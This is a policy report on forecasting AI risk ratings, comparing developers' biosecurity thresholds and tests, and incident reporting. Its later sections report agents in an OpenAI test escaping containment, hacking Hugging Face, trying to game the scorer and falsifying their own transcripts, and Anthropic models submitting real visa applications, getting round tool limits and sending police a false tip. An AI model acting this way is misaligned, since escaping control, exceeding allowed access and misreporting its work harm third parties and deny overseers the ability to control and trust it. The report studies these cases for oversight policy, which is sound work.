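Even a rating that stays in place depends on more than the model's ability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, weighs other evidence alongside the test results, so two companies with identical test results and the same thresholds could reach different ratings.

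In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user, as High for biological risk. But OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice such help, and described the rating as precautionary. It gave the same explanation for GPT-5.

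This makes it difficult to say what the forecasters got wrong. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much models could help people without expertise, and judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard for High. That may well be right, but the July rating does not establish it. A respondent who doubted that models could help novices in 2025 could have been right about the models but failed to foresee how cautious OpenAI would be. Some respondents had instead expected OpenAI to understate risks.

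Choosing the High rating without definitive evidence, as OpenAI did, is good safety practice. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the choice in *Risky Business* and recommends the approach to other developers. But this caution makes the ratings less helpful for measurement, because a rating can rise when a model becomes more capable or when the company becomes more careful, and outsiders may not know which happened.

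Forecasts of ratings are still useful because a High rating brings stronger safeguards, and lawmakers may want to know when to expect them. But forecasters should also answer a separate question about the model itself. For example, they could forecast whether novices with the model will do better by a stated amount in a specified laboratory exercise by December, and separately whether OpenAI will apply its High safeguards by then. If OpenAI applied the safeguards and the improvement did not occur, the company was being cautious, but if the improvement occurred without the safeguards in place, the framework had failed at its main purpose.

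### Biology experts and the virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, used tests instead of company ratings. The institute questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, most with doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them when AI would reach various capabilities and how each would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people.

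One of these capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. The institute then tested o3 with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and found that by April 2025 it already matched the best of five teams of virologists.

OpenAI had published related evidence in February. Every model it tested on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio beat the average human score, and deep research, which runs on an early version of o3, got up to 62 percent right. Beating the average human score is a lower standard than matching a top team, but the results suggested that the gap was already small.

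The miss suggests that test scores, and not only real dangers, can be hard to forecast, because the virology test is also just a set of questions. Forecasters probably missed because they had little published data on virology scores, whereas they had a series of published scores for software tests. The participants' expertise may not have helped much either, since the difficulty of a laboratory problem for people is a poor guide to how soon a model will solve it.

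Experts in the study also said in advance what a result would mean for the risk, which developers rarely do in public. The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virology team. The experts thought safeguards could undo most of such an increase. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if developers also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

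A policymaker can learn from these estimates which test results and protections experts consider important, but will get little evidence from events about whether the numbers are right. If no such epidemic happens in 2028, a forecast of 0.3 percent will get a Brier score of 0.000009 and one of 1.5 percent will get 0.000225. Both scores are almost perfect, although the second forecast is five times the first.

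### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey that closed on 25 January 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists its topics as benchmark scores, revenues, uplift (how much AI helps people do things) and public opinion. Developers' risk ratings are not among them, so the survey will not show whether outsiders foresaw OpenAI's latest changes. Respondents to the earlier survey had given a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise one level in a year. The rating reached Medium within weeks of that survey closing. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with mitigations for High cybersecurity capability, according to the company's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

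The answers to the 2026 survey cannot be fully scored until the year ends, but one forecast for 2026 from another group has already proved too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after that survey closed.

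In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI models could complete with 80 percent success, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. As with o3 and FrontierMath, fair scoring will have to separate people who answered before the new result from those who could have seen it.

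## Shared metrics: how developers measure help with biological weapons

Each developer rates how dangerous its models are in biology against a threshold it wrote, mostly using tests it chose, so two companies can rate equally capable models differently. People who forecast OpenAI's ratings knew they were working with OpenAI's definition, but a lawmaker who wants one rule for every developer needs results that mean the same thing across companies.

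### How the thresholds differ

A threshold for help with weapons has to specify who receives the help, what they could have done without the model, and how much harm would follow. OpenAI's High level concerns "novices", meaning anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns much the same people, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which describes people's resources more than their knowledge. The table also includes Amazon, which is one of the twelve developers on METR's list and published its framework in 2025.

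| Developer | Who gets the help | Baseline | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | None in the core wording; its 2023 policy used search engines and textbooks | Significant help to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats |
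| Google | Low- to medium-resourced actors | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon | People who are not subject experts | Other publicly available research and tools | Help that lets them reliably produce and use a weapon |

The baselines matter most. OpenAI and Google compare a model with a world that has little or no generative AI, so their baselines stay fixed. Amazon's baseline rises as public tools improve, so a model released in 2026 could stay below a threshold that an identical model would have crossed in 2024. A rising baseline makes sense if the aim is to measure what one more release adds to the danger. But a long series of releases, each adding a little, could then make novices much more dangerous without any single model crossing the threshold.

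Google uses both kinds of baseline. It rates a model's capability against a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. If those models are equally capable and have few mitigations, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

None of the four companies quantifies words such as "meaningful" or "significant" in its threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, argues that the High level is too vague because it could refer to enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Karnofsky's suggested tripwire of about 10 percent shows that a company could be more precise.

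The frameworks also differ in the scale of harm they cover. OpenAI's covers only severe harm. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for help that creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm". Google requires proportionate mitigations for a model at this level, but not the safety case it requires at the higher level.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a further threshold for new kinds of weapon. Anthropic revised its threshold in the May 2026 version of its policy "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, the old wording focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development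 of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that only saved a moderately resourced team a lot of time might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Critical level, which a model can reach by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. That wording may also change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework was coming. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels in November, when it rated both GPT-6.2 models High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

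### One result and two verdicts

Suppose 300 people with biology degrees, randomly split into three groups of 100, attempt a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for part of the work of making a weapon. Ten people succeed in the group with only the tools of 2021, 22 in the group that can also use AI models already on the market, and 25 in the group with a new, unreleased model.

Two companies can read the same result correctly and still reach different conclusions because their baselines differ. A company with OpenAI's baseline compares 25% with 10% and would probably call the rise of 15 percentage points, to two and a half times the baseline, meaningful help. A company with Amazon's baseline compares 25% with 22% and could easily decide that a 3-point rise is not material. It could add that people who succeed a quarter of the time are not doing so reliably.

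The choice of baseline also affects how large the trial must be. The standard error of the 15-point difference is about 5.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard error of the 3-point difference is about 6 points, so the trial cannot show whether the new model helped more than existing ones did. For a 3-point difference to reach twice its standard error, each group would need about 1,600 people. A developer whose baseline includes the latest public models will therefore often find no clear effect because its trials are too small.

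### The evidence developers cite

Most of the published evidence comes from questions and other tasks that a computer can grade. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life-sciences model released in October, lists eight biological and chemical tests. Four cover laboratory knowledge, protocols and troubleshooting, and the other four require the model to predict the results of experiments. None of the eight compares people who have the model with people who do not.

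The prediction tests are meant to show whether a model is near the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives indicative thresholds for three of them, set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The underlying data were unpublished, so Astra could not have memorised the answers. It scored 0.40 on a test with a threshold of 0.60, and 0.42 on one with a threshold of 0.75. On the third, where a lower score is better, it scored 13.13 against a threshold of 9.40. OpenAI admits that such thresholds are difficult to set. Because the data are private, outsiders can compare the scores only with those of other models that OpenAI chooses to test.

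SecureBio, the biosecurity group that had tested o3 on virology questions, comes closer to a common score because it gives the same tests to models from several developers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts that model at about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and above the expert baseline of 21.6 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised biology. A regulator who used only one of these tests could conclude that the newer model was more or less dangerous than its predecessor, depending on the test.

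Expert red-teaming can find what a fixed set of questions misses. SecureBio's virologists questioned versions of GPT-6.2 Astra by hand to see what they knew and whether they would answer high-risk questions. Google has also used experts to judge open-ended answers. In November 2025 it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold, because the answers were accurate and sometimes usable but generally not complete or detailed enough to make a significant difference. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5 as High by then, as a precaution. This does not mean that GPT-5 was more dangerous, since the companies used different thresholds and tests and handled uncertainty differently.

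Trials with people provide the most direct evidence but are the least common. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups of participants to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold, so it applied stronger protections.

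A larger trial in a real laboratory gave a less alarming result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI models and 7 percent of those with only the internet completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the uncertainty range ran from a moderate decrease to more than a doubling.

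Models at the time of the trial already beat most virologists on troubleshooting questions, so the trial is a strong reason not to treat a high score as proof that a novice could make a weapon. The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable. It also shows why companies should say what kind of evidence they base a rating on. If one company judges its model by written plans and another by laboratory work, the first will probably report a greater danger even if the models are equally capable.

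### Proposals for common measurement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes what the members' methods have in common, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources, a relative assessment. The developer compares a new model's scores with those of a model it has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can usually stop there. The comparison works only if testers prompt both models in the same way, check that the test questions were not in the training data, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

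A model that scores higher needs a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a step that would normally stop a novice, such as practical laboratory work, and the developer tests whether the model gets people past it. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can run a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a long sequence of steps with and without the model. The simulation measures the increase in risk more directly and does not depend on whether the experts picked the right bottleneck. The Forum notes that companies may run these methods in parallel or out of order.

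Even a shared vocabulary of this kind would help lawmakers compare companies. If one company had stopped after a relative assessment and another had run a full simulation, a lawmaker could see this and would know that the second had stronger evidence. But the Forum sets no common tests or pass marks. It accepts any method that rigorously links evidence to a conclusion about safety, so companies can still choose their own.

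Another proposal is to report results both before and after mitigations. The score before mitigations shows what someone who stole the model or got past its safeguards could obtain from it, while the score after them shows what an ordinary user can obtain. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 hazardous questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 60 percent if the tester leaves out the refusals and 36 percent if the tester counts them as failures. If the company published only the lower score, its model could appear less capable when it had only refused more questions.

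SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how a tester can separate the two. OpenAI supplied the same underlying model with different safeguards. One version had the full production protections, another had its biological classifiers (programs that detect and block hazardous exchanges) switched off, and an unreleased version had no biological safeguards. SecureBio leaves refusals out of its published knowledge scores and states that the scores do not describe the help available to ordinary users. OpenAI also supplied updated versions during the 18 days between SecureBio's first access and its final report. A result therefore needs to specify which version the tester used.

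Even a single company's scores may not be comparable over time. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its system card for GPT-6 Astra that some scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The warning concerns tests of how models respond to harmful prompts, but the same problem can arise with any test a company maintains for itself.

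STREAM is a reporting standard that tries to make such differences visible. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria in six categories, with model answers that show what good reporting looks like. The categories cover:

- how the test relates to a real threat
- how the testers built and graded it
- how hard they tried to get the model's best performance
- what the model scored
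- how people or other models scored on the same test
- how the developer drew its conclusion from the results

A company that followed STREAM could keep its own tests and thresholds, but would have to explain why a score of, say, 60 percent was or was not worrying. Outsiders can also apply the checklist without the company's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three model reports that developers published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The first version of the standard concentrates on benchmarks, so it is less useful for judging trials with people. A separate standard, AEF-1, is meant for outside testers, and SecureBio reviewed its own assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against it.

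Governments could go further and run the tests themselves. In late 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release, including for biological capabilities. A government institute can test every developer's model with the same questions and the same amount of effort. It can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons and keep the questions secret so that companies cannot train on them. But the public may see little of the results. Several developers already give government institutes much more detail about their tests than they publish, which helps those institutes but does not allow independent biologists to find mistakes.

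### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published their findings separately on 27 August.

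The tests measured behaviour, not biological knowledge. OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed their developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts and schemed against their users. Claude handled conflicting instructions well but generally resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

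Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation, sabotage and cooperation with misuse. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse, and in simulated conversations they gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, including some about biological weapons. OpenAI might have found this in its own tests, but a competitor has less reason to play it down.

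The results still do not place the models on a common scale. Each company used tests that it had developed largely on its own models, and Anthropic cautioned against treating its findings as an exact comparison. A model could do worse on a rival's tests because the testers did not know how to get its best performance, or because its developer had never trained it for the kind of situation being tested.

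A version for biology could deal with part of this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic would each run both sets of tests on the same two models, so each model would get two scores on every test. If those two scores were very different, the difference would have to come from how the companies ran the test. A regulator would then know how much of the gap between two published scores to attribute to the tester.

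### The case against standardising early

A test may stop measuring anything useful before a regulator has finished writing a rule that requires every company to use it. For example, OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a carefully checked set of 500 software problems, and it became one of the main measures of progress in coding. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them. A small difference between two leading models' scores could therefore result from either fault.

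Biology tests can also stop being useful. OpenAI retired two in the GPT-6 Astra card. In one, a label in the test's software revealed how many correct answers each problem had, and some versions of the model noticed. The other graded answers against a different AI system's predictions instead of laboratory results, so a model could score well by copying that system's mistakes. A rule requiring these tests in 2025 would have kept companies running them after their flaws were known.

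Developers may also train towards a test that decides whether they can sell a model. If the test measures a dangerous capability, they would be tempted to make the model score worse. A company could, even unintentionally, train its model to fail the official questions while leaving it just as useful to someone who phrases a request differently. Keeping the questions secret would help, but a company that tests its own model has to see them.

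Using a variety of tests also has advantages while nobody knows which ones best predict real harm. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new kinds. In one, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 private results from seven academics. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. A standard written two years earlier would probably have concentrated on question-and-answer tests, and companies that had to pay for those might have spent less on finding better ones.

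These are good arguments against a single compulsory set of tests but much weaker ones against common reporting, because companies can describe different tests in the same way. A company that follows STREAM reports the information that exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified, such as how the testers graded answers, and STREAM would still apply after the company replaced the test.

Tests can also change without making new results incomparable with old ones. SecureBio has written a second version of its virology test that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts, and for now it runs both. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8 percent on the old version and 57.7 on the new one, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on each. This agreement suggests that shortcuts did not account for much of these models' scores, and it lets SecureBio retire the old version and still compare new models with earlier ones.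 Similarly, OpenAI published Astra's results on the two biology tests it was about to retire.

Common reporting could make companies' disagreement over baselines easy to see, though it cannot make them agree on one. If a trial had separate groups for old tools, existing public models and the new model, as in the example of the 300 graduates, each company could apply its own threshold to the published numbers. A legislator who preferred another company's baseline could use that one instead, without a new trial.

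## Incident and near-miss reporting: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Incidents are better evidence than capability tests of whether a developer's safeguards will hold when something unplanned happens, and of how soon its staff will notice if they fail. Capability tests are poor evidence on both points because they show what a model can do under conditions that a tester chose. The best documented incident so far happened during a capability test.

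In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents (models that use tools and act on their own) in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained credentials for production systems and copied private source code. KQED noted that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents going on the offensive without authorisation.

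### Who told whom, and when

OpenAI's report gives most of the dates. The breach came after several weeks of smaller events, some of which OpenAI's staff saw at the time.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission. Around this time, a team at OpenAI notices some of the activity. |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to agents scanning OpenAI's research network. The on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
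| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilds the service, reports a flaw to its maker and resumes the evaluations. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion itself, announces it without knowing who was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
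| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials. The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Fortune (2026) listed the week's delay among the main revelations in OpenAI's report. On 17 July OpenAI was still asking Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents had breached, whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another, although another team had seen some of it in May.

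OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning. It says the new system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the system with this incident in mind, so its performance on a different incident will be better evidence of how well it works.

### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the breach. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. This was far more than three people could read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

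They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the hack as essentially an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they were looking for a general way to trick the scorer into passing them. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

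METR also found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsification, all small in scale. Future investigators will have to account for this, because an agent's transcript is usually the main record of what it did.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had investigated the breach or what it planned to change. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

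METR also says it knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but it shows a weakness of voluntary investigations, since the investigator needs the company's goodwill to be invited again. OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is fairly frank, but METR did not check it. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, is still an open question.

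### Whether the law required a report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
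- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach caused no harm on that scale. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

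The clause on deception comes closest to covering the incident. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests hacking, so it was arguably not designed to elicit the falsified transcripts. But the law also requires a materially greater catastrophic risk, and whether there was one is a matter of judgement. METR published its findings on the transcripts 16 days after the hearing, so state officials may not have had the most relevant facts when they gave their view.

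New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered events such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The breach might well have qualified under that version. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so the same obstacles to covering the breach would apply. Developers' duties under the act do not begin until 2027. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), the law also created an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents.

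The effect of a 72-hour deadline also depends heavily on when the clock starts. If it had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, a report would have been due on 23 July. A clock started on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, would have made the report due on 8 July, three days before the break-in.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These include incidents that cause death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days for most kinds of serious harm,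 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code allows two days for disrupted infrastructure and ten for deaths.

Cybersecurity breaches are therefore a separate category under the Code, whereas California's law generally requires an injury or a catastrophic risk. This helps explain why OpenAI notified the EU and had no duty to notify California. On 31 July, Commission officials told Reuters that OpenAI had informed them before going public (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI had made the connection only on 20 July and published on 21 July, so it notified the Commission well within the five days.

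But EU law may not have required the notification. The AI Act's reporting duty applies to models that a company has placed on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale, though the version in the test had fewer safeguards. One official said the Commission had yet to decide whether to follow up "more formally".

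Another of OpenAI's incidents fits the EU categories even less well. For two months, its agents used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, which declined to say when it received the report.

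### What aviation learned from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

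The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 as a response to this problem. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report mistakes and hazards confidentially. The reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes details that could identify people. Someone who reports within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence for an unintentional violation, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA alerts the FAA to urgent hazards, publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons and keeps a public database.

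Near misses are valuable partly because they outnumber serious incidents. If one escape in a hundred causes serious harm, a regulator who hears only about serious harm will miss the other 99, which could show which safeguards fail most often and which ones stop an escape from getting worse. The events at OpenAI in late June and early July were near misses of this kind, and outsiders learned of them only because of the breach that followed.

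An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system could have given the OpenAI team that noticed the activity in May somewhere to report it outside the company. But there are so few leading developers that readers could often easily guess which one a report concerned, even without names. Aviation's system also mainly protects individuals who fear for their licences, whereas in AI the company itself may be liable.

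### Two proposals for AI

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report incidents and near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts. Developers would also give governments commercially sensitive information about training and planned uses, which competitors would not see. Only developers that contributed information would receive it from others. If the scheme were voluntary, developers could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith.

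Reciprocity gives companies a reason to join, but it would also leave those that stay out unaware of known dangers, much as TWA's pilots were in 1974. It would be safer to send urgent warnings to every developer and reserve the more detailed analysis for members.

After the breach, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, made seven recommendations to lawmakers:

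- make near misses reportable
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer
- specify what data developers must preserve
- pilot safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection when they report early and candidly
- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry

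Most of these recommendations address something that went wrong in July. With better tracing, Hugging Face could have learned whose agents were attacking it several days before the two companies compared evidence. Rules on preserving data would help because METR's records missed a small fraction of the agents' activity. The recommendation on independent investigations would probably change the most, provided the company under investigation could not set the scope. GovAI notes that even the EU's system does not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons.

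### Anthropic's visa applications and the federal response

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cases that were less serious than the Hugging Face breach but harder to classify. In one, Anthropic asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the episode and the government's reaction.

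Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

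In July, another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the delay much, since Anthropic took about two months to discover the tip but only days or weeks to report it.

The White House responded on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its findings. Its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, and called this process "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The task force later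 asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process.

A week after the announcement, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, including securing the systems that monitor agents, preserving evidence, and notifying the government and affected parties. Companies do have a reporting obligation, but it has no stated penalty.

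The guidance's definitions may prove more useful than the White House's announcement. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. An action that an attacker tricked the agent into taking does not count as uninstructed. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

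The Hugging Face breach clearly meets this definition. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which staff found on 5 July, seems to meet it too. Neither event was reportable under California's law. The visa applications probably also meet the definition, even though no hacking was involved, because the model left the practice environment for a live government website. The agencies also recommend that companies verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

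The agencies expect to revise this work. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May, before the breach, with more than 400 participants. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists plans to update NIST's guidelines and to work on collecting evidence and sharing incident information.

### Sharing between developers

Developers already share some of this information privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that rates AI companies on safety, says it is unclear how members use the agreement.

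The weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment seem to fall under the agreement, since other developers run similar tests. If OpenAI had shared the events of June through the Forum, its competitors could have checked their own systems a month sooner. Outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI did. A private agreement may protect developers from one another's mistakes, but policymakers also need to see the information to learn from it.

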